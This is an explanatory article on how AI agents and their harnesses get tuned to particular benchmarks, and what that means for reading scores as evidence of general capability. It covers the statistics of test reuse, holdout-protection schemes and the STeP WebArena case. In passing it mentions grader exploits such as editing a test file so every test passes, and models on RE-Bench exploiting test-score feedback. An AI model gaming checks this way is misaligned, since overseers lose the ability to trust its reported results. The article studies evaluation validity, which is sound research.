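# Tuning AI agents to particular benchmarks, and what their scores then show about general capability

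## Agents, harnesses, benchmarks and the claims made from scores

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. The software, called a harness or, in many papers, a "scaffold", turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results so the model can write its next step. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory, checks and control logic around the model. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, and often cite the scores as evidence of how capable AI systems have become.

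A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. Starace wrote in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) that published scores "conflate what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do". A developer can raise a score by using a better model or by fitting the harness to the test, and a leaderboard shows the same rise either way. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress in agent scores comes from such fitting, and about whether it is a problem.

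### One repair, from prompt to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the log of a complete software repair by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model is long out of date, but agents still work in the same loop. The task came from requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had complained that when a program gave the request type as raw bytes, b'GET', the library turned it into the text "b'GET'" instead of "GET", and the server replied 404 Not Found.

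The harness first gave the model an explanation of the commands and reply format, a worked example from another task, the text of the complaint and six tips. The model replied with a few sentences of reasoning and one command, a search for the file mentioned in the complaint. The harness ran the search and returned two matches. The model dismissed one as a leftover of the build process and opened the other. The harness displayed the first 100 of the file's 671 lines. The faulty call was not among them, so the model searched the file for the function's name, found the call on line 428 and jumped there. It added a check that decodes the value first if it consists of bytes. It then wrote and ran a small script that sent the problematic kind of request. The response was normal, so the model deleted the script and issued the submit command. The harness collected the changes into a patch, a file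 that lists lines to add and remove, and the patch passed the benchmark's tests.

The library's maintainers had fixed the fault by calling a conversion function that already existed elsewhere in their code. The agent's version behaves identically but does not use that function. Yang and colleagues say this may make the code harder to maintain, which the tests do not measure.

The model diagnosed the bug, wrote the new code and decided to check it, although one of the six tips had recommended reproducing the bug. The harness contributed the search, viewing and editing commands, the 100-line window, a syntax checker that rejected broken edits, a rule that shortened all but the last five outputs to one line each, and a spending limit of $4. With these parts, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of a 300-task test set, compared with 11.0% using an ordinary command line. More recent harnesses can be much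 simpler. In EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic*, a set-up for running such tasks, the model gets a command line inside a sealed-off copy of the project, explores and edits the files, and prints a completion marker when its patch is ready.

### Five benchmarks

The repair above is one of 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects. An agent receives the report or request and the codebase. Its patch counts only if it passes the tests that failed before the human fix and still passes the tests of existing functions. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. According to the SWE-bench team, human annotators checked that these tasks are clearly described, correctly tested and solvable.

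WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for collaborative software development. The tasks come from 241 templates, with about three variants each. The grader checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site, not the steps the agent took. Humans succeeded on 78.24% of tasks, and the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 succeeded on 14.41%.

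GAIA consists of 466 questions for a general assistant, each with one short correct answer. One of the easier questions asks for the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial as listed on a government website. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) sorted the questions into three levels by how many steps and tools human annotators needed. The easiest level requires at most five steps and one tool, while the hardest allows sequences of any length. They withheld the answers to 300 of the questions.

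Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks for agents that work through a command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task comes with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, tests and a reference solution (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*). The benchmark also has a plain reference harness, Terminus 2, which gives the model only a terminal to type into.

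*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) puts an agent into small turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal. It scores each level by dividing a good human player's action count by the agent's and squaring the result, so an agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%.

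### Where tailoring gets in

Tailoring means fitting a harness, or a model's training, to one benchmark, either on purpose or through repeated tuning. Prompts are the easiest part to tailor. Yang and colleagues, for example, wrote the six tips in SWE-agent's prompt by running the agent on a set of practice tasks, reading the logs of its failures, and adding advice against each recurring mistake. Some of the advice, such as reproducing the bug first, would help any programmer, but some concerns only SWE-agent's own commands.

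Developers can also tune an agent through its choice of tools. Yang and colleagues chose the size of the file window, the handling of old outputs and the randomness of the model's replies by trying combinations and keeping the best. Control flow, meaning the order of steps and the rules for retrying, checking and stopping, leaves even more room for tuning, because a developer can write the solution path into it. STeP, a WebArena agent, did this extensively, with hand-written routines for that benchmark's tasks.

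A developer also decides which result to report. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves when only one attempt per task counts. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on a GAIA agent, instead takes as its main metric the chance that at least one of N independent runs is correct. These measures can give very different scores. Over six runs on the 300-task set, for example, SWE-agent solved an average of 17.94% of the tasks per run, but 32.67% at least once. A developer can also choose between results from different harnesses and model settings. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) has one GAIA entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% and another at 57.6%, and an announcement could truthfully give either as the model's score.

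Finally, developers can tailor the model itself to a benchmark. Pi and colleagues converted about 230,000 existing mathematics, coding and software-repair prompts to Terminal-Bench's format, using the prompt of its reference harness, and added synthetic tasks with the same file structure. Training on data from this pipeline raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%. The model may well have become better at command-line work in general, but the score cannot show how much of the gain came from that rather than from familiarity with the benchmark's conventions.

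An agent can be tailored to a benchmark without its model having seen the answers. Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, and it can inflate a score even under a harness that nobody has tuned. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) consider overfitting of the agent a more serious problem than contamination, because a developer can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent, whereas a model only encounters them in training. They point out that a lookup table could in principle get full marks on many agent benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation has released something close to that, a harness that scores 100% on all of the foundation's public games by replaying human play. A grader exploit earns a passing mark without doing the task, for example by altering the test file so that every test passes. A tailored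 agent, by contrast, may really do each task in the benchmark, but it is doubtful whether it could do others.

To measure how much of an agent's improvement carries over to new tasks, researchers divide the tasks into two sets. The builders, or a program that automatically rewrites the harness, use results on the development tasks to improve the agent. The held-out tasks have no influence on its design or selection. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for instance, splits Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 held out, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. If tuning raises an agent's score by ten points on the development tasks and four on the held-out tasks, the adaptation gap, which is the development gain minus the held-out gain, is six points. The four-point gain on held-out tasks is called transfer, a term that also covers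 gains on other benchmarks or in other domains. These figures are rough when the sets are this small, since a single task among the 36 is worth nearly three points.

### From "solves these tasks" to "is generally capable"

People rarely cite a score only to show that an agent solved certain tasks. They usually infer that the agent can do that kind of task, then that it works in the domain, and finally that it, or AI as a whole, is becoming generally capable. Benchmark creators have encouraged these inferences. SWE-bench tests bug fixes in 12 Python projects, and Jimenez and colleagues wrote that advances on it are steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". Mialon and colleagues went further and wrote that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably count as a competent general AI.

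Each step needs its own evidence. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality that a benchmark can aim at, and hold that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material must differ from what its builders worked with. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by level and checked whether each had a suitable hold-out, giving credit even for a stated plan to create one.

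| Claim | Level in Kapoor and colleagues | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this kind of task under the same conditions | Distribution-specific | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Does this kind of task when conditions change | Task-specific | Shifted samples, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Works in this domain | Domain-general | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
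| Is generally capable | General-purpose | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Of the 17 benchmarks, 5 could support the claim they seemed to be built for, and 7 had no hold-out and no announced plan for one. The count dates from 2024 and involved guesswork, since the intended level of generality is unclear in many benchmark papers. WebArena, for example, could be meant to test particular website tasks or web use in general, but it lacks the hold-out needed for either. The first would require changes to the sites over time, and the second would require kinds of tasks that builders have never seen. GAIA's 300 withheld answers protect against copying, but builders can still read all the questions. The 53 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks come from the same pool as the other 36, so success on them mostly supports a claim about tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are a stricter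 test than any of these because they are designed to differ from the public ones.

Papers use the word "general" inconsistently. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that some papers called an agent generalizable because it moved objects in several indoor settings, others because it also did so outdoors, and others because it handled shopping and travel websites. It also distinguishes a general framework from a general agent. A framework may give good results in any domain once someone supplies training data for that domain, yet produce an agent that fails in every other domain. A harness design that tops several leaderboards after separate tuning for each would be general only as a framework.

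### Two readings of the same scores

Some argue that much of the reported progress comes from fitting agents to the tests. Kapoor and colleagues stress that developers take shortcuts "even unintentionally" when a benchmark permits them, and that the resulting agents are fragile. The ARC Prize Foundation objects that when a harness contains strategies for one benchmark, the score measures the human intelligence that went into designing the harness. According to *TerminalWorld* (2026), tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers actually do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work.

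On the other view, scores mostly track general improvement, and fitting an agent to its task is ordinary engineering. A company that wants bugs fixed has good reason to give its agent good tools for fixing them. The SWE-bench team calls the varied harnesses on its main leaderboard "totally valid solutions", though it uses one fixed, minimal harness to compare models. Even Kapoor and colleagues grant that STeP's design made sense for its developers' purpose, which was to perform tasks known in advance. Harnesses also matter for elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. A clumsy harness makes a model look weaker than it is, so people who hold this view would consider some of what critics call tailoring to be part of a fair test.

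Defenders of this view can point to signs of transfer in the older work. Yang and colleagues developed SWE-agent's interface for GPT-4 Turbo, but with Claude 3 Opus, another company's model, the agent still solved 10.5% of SWE-bench, not far below the 12.5% it solved with GPT-4 Turbo. The same configuration, with little more than a new worked example, also did well on a separate set of short debugging problems. Good harness ideas can also become part of the models themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, despite its strictness, traces OpenAI's o1 model back to chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a technique applied from outside the model to make it reason in steps. Pi and colleagues expect elaborate harnesses to matter less as models improve.

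The disagreement is largely about transfer, which can be measured. If the first position is right, adaptation gaps should be large, and gains should shrink or vanish on tasks the builders had not seen. If the second is right, most of a gain should remain on unseen tasks, models should rank in roughly the same order when the harness changes, and agents with higher scores should also do better at other work. The answer may well differ from step to step, since a harness improvement can help with every Python repair but not with web tasks.

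## Why repeated tuning on a fixed test inflates scores: the theory

Suppose a developer builds 50 versions of an agent. They differ in the wording of a prompt, the size of a file window or the rule for retrying, but in the long run every version solves 70% of tasks. The developer runs each version once on a benchmark and publishes the best score. That score will almost certainly exceed 70%, by an amount that depends heavily on how many tasks the benchmark has.

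### The best of many equal versions

An agent's score varies by chance from run to run, because a language model can reply differently to the same prompt. The standard error is the typical distance between one run's score and the long-run average. If an agent has the same probability p of solving each of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7, it is 2.05 percentage points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 4.86 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

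Scores from repeated runs roughly follow a bell curve, so the best of k runs exceeds the average by about the standard error times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 draws, that expected maximum is 2.25, so the best of 50 versions scores about 4.6 points above the average on a benchmark of 500 tasks and about 10.9 points above it on a benchmark of 89.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which reduces the gain. Suppose the agent always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average is still 70%, but only the last group's results vary by chance. The variance per task falls from 0.21 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the gains from picking the best of 50 fall to about 2.2 and 5.3 points.

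| Versions tried | Expected maximum of the draws | Gain on 500 tasks, equal difficulty | Gain on 500 tasks, mixed difficulty | Gain on 89 tasks, equal difficulty | Gain on 89 tasks, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

The mixed case is probably closer to reality. If SWE-agent had been equally likely to solve every task, the six runs described earlier would have solved about 70% of the tasks at least once. They solved less than a third, so the agent must have had almost no chance on many tasks and a good chance on others.

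The calculation assumes that luck is independent from task to task and from one version's run to the next, which is not quite true. WebArena's copy of a discussion forum limits how often an agent can post, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that posting tasks are much more likely to fail when they run one after another. Linked failures like these make scores vary more between runs, which raises the best score. But 50 versions that give nearly identical replies have fewer than 50 independent chances to get lucky, so the gain shrinks. If some versions really are better, picking the top score also tends to find a real improvement, though no one can tell from the score alone how much of the gain is luck.

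Error bars would help readers judge this, but agent papers rarely include them, partly because repeated runs are expensive. At SWE-agent's spending limit, one run over all of SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000. When Kapoor and colleagues re-ran published agents five times each, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five. Reporting lucky runs would produce that pattern, but so would faulty grading, and they found some of that too.

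### Luck and fit

A developer who suspects that the winning version was just lucky can run it again. If all the versions are equally good, the new scores will cluster around 70% and the advantage will disappear. Fitting to the particular tasks is harder to detect.

Suppose the agents have no randomness, so each version always solves the same tasks. Each would solve 70% of an endless supply of similar tasks, though not the same 70%. Some versions will happen to suit the benchmark's 89 tasks better than others. If the versions' successes were unrelated, the arithmetic would be the same as before, and the best of 50 would again score about 10.9 points above its true 70%. Repeated runs would all give that same inflated score, so researchers also need held-out tasks to detect the inflation.

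Those tasks also must not be close variants of the ones used for tuning. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how agents game machine-learning tasks, lists three routes by which information about a test can reach a model. Related samples can end up on both sides of the split, test samples can be near-duplicates of training samples, and someone can query the same test repeatedly. The first can happen with WebArena, which builds several tasks from each template. A random split would put variants of one template in both halves, so a routine written for one variant would seem to transfer to new tasks.

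### Adaptive overfitting

In the examples so far, all 50 versions existed before anyone saw a score. Real developers look at one version's results and use them to design the next, a practice that statisticians call adaptive analysis. This can inflate a score far more than picking the best version from a fixed list.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this on pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Half the records formed a training set and half a holdout, which is test data that nobody trains on. Their simulated analyst took the 500 attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation in the holdout was also strong enough and had the same sign, and classified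 records by a vote among them. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but no better than chance on fresh data.

The analyst gained 13 points because each check against the holdout fitted the design slightly to the holdout's noise, and the vote added these small biases together. Picking the luckiest of many classifiers fixed in advance cannot explain a gain this large. With 10,000 records the standard error is half a point, so even the best of a million such classifiers would gain only about 2.4 points.

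*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the general bounds. For k versions fixed in advance and n test items, the largest error grows no faster than √(log k / n). For versions chosen adaptively, it can grow like √(k / n). Going from 10 versions to 1,000 triples log k, so in the fixed case a test three times as large is enough to hold the error steady. In the adaptive worst case, the test has to be 100 times as large. Both formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the error grows but not its size in points. The adaptive bound describes a deliberate attack, and ordinary tuning may never come close to it.

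How much a developer can overfit depends on how much the test reveals. Dwork and colleagues prove a version of this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). If everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into b bits, at most 2^b histories could have led to the next step, and the probability of a misleading result rises by at most a factor of 2^b. Agent benchmarks usually reveal a lot. A total score on 89 tasks has 90 possible values, which is less than 7 bits, but a list of which tasks passed can carry up to 89 bits. A developer who reads the logs, as SWE-agent's builders did with their practice tasks, learns far more.

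Agents can also adapt to the test themselves while they work. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning assignments in which people and models could submit preliminary solutions and see their scores on a test set. According to *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), people had little time to use this feedback within the eight-hour limit, but models raised their test scores by quickly trying many slightly different solutions.

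### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy for overfitting to a test is to reveal less about the test. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that does this. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can check results against the holdout only through the algorithm. For each check, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training average. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times.

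An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask many questions. In theory, the number can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the corrections stay within the budget. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

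In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied the same idea to public leaderboards. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a score can improve at most about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test. Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n test examples, the error of the published best score grows at most like the cube root of (log k)/n. On an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would raise the Ladder's bound by about a quarter and the ordinary one tenfold.

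The paper also reports an attack on both an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder. The attacker submitted random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions, kept the submissions that happened to score above half, and combined them by majority vote. This produced a high score on the ordinary leaderboard without any skill, while the score under the Ladder stayed within the range expected from chance.

Neither method would be easy to use for today's agent benchmarks. Developers can usually download the tasks and the grader and run them privately as often as they like, so nobody can withhold the scores. A secret test set would solve that problem, but it would have to be very large. For the Ladder, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds and to the inverse cube of the error the organisers will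 accept. For one account and an error of five points (0.05), the inverse cube is 8,000, before constants and logarithms, which is already more than the number of tasks in any of the main agent benchmarks.

### The lookup table as the limiting case

The leaderboard attack is laborious because the attacker sees only total scores and has to infer the hidden answers from them. An agent developer can often read each task, see whether the agent passed it, and write code for it. In the extreme case, the developer could build the lookup table that Kapoor and colleagues mention, a harness that recognises a task from its text and returns a stored solution. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, each entry adds 1.1 percentage points. A full table scores 100% on the benchmark but solves no other tasks, so its adaptation gap equals its entire gain.

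Such an agent, which nobody would publish as a serious result, is at one end of a scale from benchmark-specific to general. A rule that applies to one benchmark task is effectively a table entry. A rule about how one website builds its addresses helps with every task on that site until the site changes. The tip in SWE-agent's prompt about reproducing bugs is near the general end. One way to judge any part of a harness is therefore by how often it would be used outside the benchmark. Length is another rough guide, for the same reason that Dwork and colleagues count bits. One short instruction that raises the score on a hundred different tasks cannot contain a hundred answers, but thousands of lines of special cases might.

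### Why older benchmarks held up

Worst-case bounds suggest that the best-known tests in machine learning should have become useless years ago. Researchers competed intensely for almost a decade on the same test images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt both test sets from the original sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on the rebuilt sets.

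Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Despite their size, these drops don't fit the pattern expected from overfitting. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they tended to lose less. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the models finished in almost the same order.

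Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably slightly harder. They had asked crowd workers to select the photographs that matched each category. In the main ImageNet test, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image. When the researchers used the images that workers selected most often, which averaged 93%, the 12-point drop became a 2-point gain. Reuse of the test could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave their order unchanged.

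Contests on the website Kaggle come closer to settling that. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The split is usually random, so neither part should be harder than the other. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each; the busiest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247. The researchers saw some signs of mild overfitting among the top submissions, but even there the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

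They compared scores rather than changes in rank because entrants with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that years of ordinary tuning don't necessarily ruin a test.

### Whether the same protection covers agents

The exceptions in the Kaggle data look much like agent benchmarks. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. In one, the split was not random. Three others had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so Roelofs and colleagues treated it as small too. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples. None of the main agent benchmarks comes near this. Even SWE-bench, the largest of them, draws on only a dozen projects, so it is more like the seven-person data than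 a large set of independent examples. The Kaggle outliers show that the reassuring results come from large tests, but they do not prove that small tests cause adaptive overfitting, because small tests are also noisier.

Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why image benchmarks survived repeated tuning, but can't choose between them. One comes from Blum and Hardt: researchers who only ask whether a new model clearly beats the old one are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. An agent developer can do the same, but on 89 tasks a clear improvement means several points, and many useful changes are smaller than that. A developer who keeps every change that gains one task will also keep changes that gained it by chance.

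The other reason is that image researchers chose from a narrow range of models. They trained similar networks by similar methods on the same training images, and nobody wrote code for individual test photographs. Agents are also similar in some ways, since many use the same few language models and so tend to fail on the same tasks. But their harnesses can contain any instruction, including instructions about particular tasks.

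Feldman and colleagues identify a third protection, the number of possible answers. When each item has m equally plausible answers, an attacker needs at least about m times as many queries to gain the same advantage. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries. A software patch or a short answer in GAIA has far more than 1,000 possible forms, so guessing from total scores would gain almost nothing. A large number of possible answers gives little protection once a developer can read the task and work out the solution.

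Cost may protect agent benchmarks better than any of these. A developer who pays thousands of dollars for each full run will not make 35,000 runs. Automatic search weakens this protection because a program can propose and test new harnesses without taking up a person's time. Experiments with automatic search have measured the adaptation gap directly. Serious inflation is possible in theory when the test is small and the code is task-specific, but theory alone cannot establish how much inflation ordinary developers produce.

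Even the encouraging results from older benchmarks support only some of the claims people make from scores. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt stresses that model rankings carried over from one image dataset to another, but absolute scores did not. When researchers built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible, and retrained the main ImageNet models on it, the models came out in the same order. By analogy, a leaderboard might rank two agents correctly and still be a poor guide to the share of real tasks either could do.

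### Training on the test task

Hardt doubts that even rankings are as stable for language models as they were for ImageNet models. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on different and often undisclosed data. One model may beat another because its developers prepared it better for that kind of test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much training on the test task affects scores. They use the term for choosing training data based on knowledge of a test's format or subject, for instance by adding question-and-answer examples. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to see any of the test questions, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Among 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, they compared those trained before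 November 2023 with those trained after on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When models had used the same amount of computing power in their main training, the newer ones scored higher by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material. To check this explanation, the researchers gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models. Those copies outscored the others by about as much as the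 newer models had originally led.

A further experiment suggests that familiarity with the format mattered more than remembered answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead under the standard scoring, which takes the model's answer to be the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options in a multiple-choice question instead, newer models had a lead similar to the one on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped under both methods.

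These models were answering questions, not acting as agents, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents. The mechanism probably does, because developers now train models on tasks in the format of agent benchmarks, as Pi and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench. It is a mistake to read such a model's lead over an unprepared one as a lead in general ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them. For agents, a fair comparison would also need equal effort on each harness, and it could include only models whose owners let outsiders train them.

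## What inspection of agents and benchmarks shows

It is hard for outsiders to tell what a developer has trained a model on. A harness is easier to examine because it is ordinary text and code. If its builders publish it, anyone can read it and judge which parts would be useful outside the benchmark.

### STeP on WebArena

In mid-2024, STeP had the top score on WebArena's leaderboard, 35.8%. That was more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP contained hard-coded routines for WebArena's tasks.

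*SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that runs on GPT-4 Turbo and starts with a general prompt for using a browser. It can call any of 14 routines, each a separate prompt with instructions for one kind of subtask, such as finding an order or a forum user. A routine can call other routines, or itself, and returns its result when it finishes. To choose the routines, Sodhi and colleagues grouped WebArena's tasks by the operations they required. The 14 routines cover at least 50 of the 170 kinds of request they counted in the benchmark, and the routine for searching past orders alone covers 30 tasks.

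The paper prints the routines' instructions, which range from general good sense to facts about a single website:

| Instruction in STeP's prompts | Where it would help |
|---|---|
| Work out sums one addition at a time | Any task with arithmetic |
| Make a note of each order page visited, to avoid opening it again | Any long search through a website |
| To find a forum user, add "/user/" and the name to the site's address | Sites that build addresses the same way |
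| To sort products by price, add a particular ending to the page's address | Shops that build addresses the same way |
| For places near CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), first centre the map on the university, then search without the letters "CMU" | WebArena's map site |
| If asked to change the delivery address of an order, reply that this is not possible | WebArena's shop, and others with the same restriction |

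Kapoor and colleagues use the forum instruction as their example of a brittle rule, because it fails if the site changes its address format. The delivery instruction is even more like a lookup table, since it lets the model answer a kind of request without looking at the shop. At a shop that does allow such changes, the agent would wrongly refuse.

Sodhi and colleagues report that STeP scored 33.5% on 804 of the 812 tasks. Kapoor and colleagues could find no clear reason for leaving out the other eight, but the omission hardly matters, because STeP would still have scored 33.2% if it had failed all of them.

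### How brittle steps add up

Kapoor and colleagues argue that even small risks of failure compound, because an agent may call routines dozens of times in one task. Suppose a website has changed a little since the builders wrote their routines, and each call still works with probability p. If calls fail independently and any failure ruins the task, all k calls work with probability p^k. At p = 0.98, that is 82% for 10 calls and 62% for 24. At p = 0.95, it is 60% for 10 calls and 29% for 24.

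This probably overstates the danger for STeP. Its WebArena runs averaged 10 actions, so dozens of calls in one task must have been unusual. Failures also tend to be correlated. If a forum changes its address format, the routine for finding users fails every time, so calling it five times is no riskier than calling it once. A model that lands on an error page can go back and look for a link.

Websites change often enough to break code that relies on their details. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use. Its browser tasks partly relied on live websites, and its grading code looked for particular elements on those sites. By 2025, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks. An agent with hard-coded addresses and button names would depend on the same kind of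 detail.

### What STeP was for

STeP's builders wanted a good way to combine routines for tasks they knew in advance, and they tested their approach beyond WebArena. On 45 simple browser exercises from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 72% for a single prompt covering everything. They also ran it on three live airline websites, and it could search for flights on two of them even though its worked examples came only from the third.

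The method of combining routines therefore seems fairly general, but the routines are domain-specific. Sodhi and colleagues list this as a limitation, because for every new domain, someone who knows it has to identify the common subtasks and write instructions for them. They wrote seven new routines for MiniWoB++. STeP is thus more a general framework, in the sense explained earlier, than a general agent.

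Knowledge of particular websites can be valuable in its own right. *JEF-Hinter* (2025) describes a system that extracts hints from a web agent's past attempts, intended for organisations that repeat the same workflows. Experienced employees use similar shortcuts. The paper tests the system with hints from other versions of the same task, and separately with hints from different tasks only, so readers can distinguish familiarity with a task from familiarity with a site.

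STeP's leaderboard entry did not include this distinction. Kapoor and colleagues object mainly to how others might read the score. For example, a company might use the leaderboard to choose an agent for websites that STeP's builders never saw.

### How many points the routines were worth

STeP's prompts show how tailoring could have raised its score, but not by how much. Comparisons by Sodhi and colleagues give a partial answer. Earlier GPT-4 agents with one general prompt had scored about 15%. The researchers put as many of STeP's instructions and examples as would fit into a single prompt. This agent scored 20% with a limit of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 23% with a limit of 8,000. Dividing the material into routines raised the score to 33%.

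By this calculation, about 10 points came from how the harness organised the instructions. At most 8 came from the instructions themselves, since the newer model may account for some of those 8. But the organisation may have helped only because there was so much site-specific advice. The researchers did not run the routines with that advice removed. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, which is reasonable given its code, but they did not test this.

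The results for each website suggest that the routines produced much of STeP's gain. On the forum, STeP scored 59%, compared with 11% for the earlier agent, and on the other four sites it gained between 14 and 18 points. Sodhi and colleagues write that the gains were largest where the routines covered more of the requests. However, the forum score may be too high, because posting limits there affected 30 of STeP's 129 tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues found a log in which a blocked post counted as a success.

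### Comparable choices in other agents

Some code is useful only on a benchmark but does not make the agent less general. WebArena's tasks refer to real sites such as Reddit and GitLab, but the agent works on copies with different addresses, which can confuse the model. The harness in *WebChallenger* (2026) replaces the copies' addresses with the real ones in everything the model reads, and reverses the change before the model's commands reach the browser. This only corrects a quirk of the simulation. The same harness does give the agent an advantage by having the model pick the sites it needs from a full list of the benchmark's websites, whereas on the open web it would have to find them. The agent's settings are the same on four benchmarks, except for how long and how deeply it explores each site beforehand, so its builders cannot have tuned it closely to each one.

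Builders of software-repair agents can fit the order of steps to the benchmark. *Agentless* (2024) describes a harness for SWE-bench that fixes the steps in advance instead of letting the model decide what to do next. The model first locates the fault, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines, and then writes several candidate patches. Finally, it writes tests meant to reproduce the reported problem, and the harness ranks the patches by their results on the best of these tests and on the project's existing ones.

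The last step closely resembles SWE-bench's grading, but it is also what a careful programmer would do, so the pipeline should help with most bug reports in any project that has tests. It would help little with configuring a system, as some Terminal-Bench tasks require, because there is no faulty line to find. The fixed order of steps also limits the pipeline within software repair. *PatchPilot* (2025), which presents a later repair agent, contrasts Agentless with agents such as SWE-agent, in which the model plans its own steps. It points out that Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis when the patches fail.

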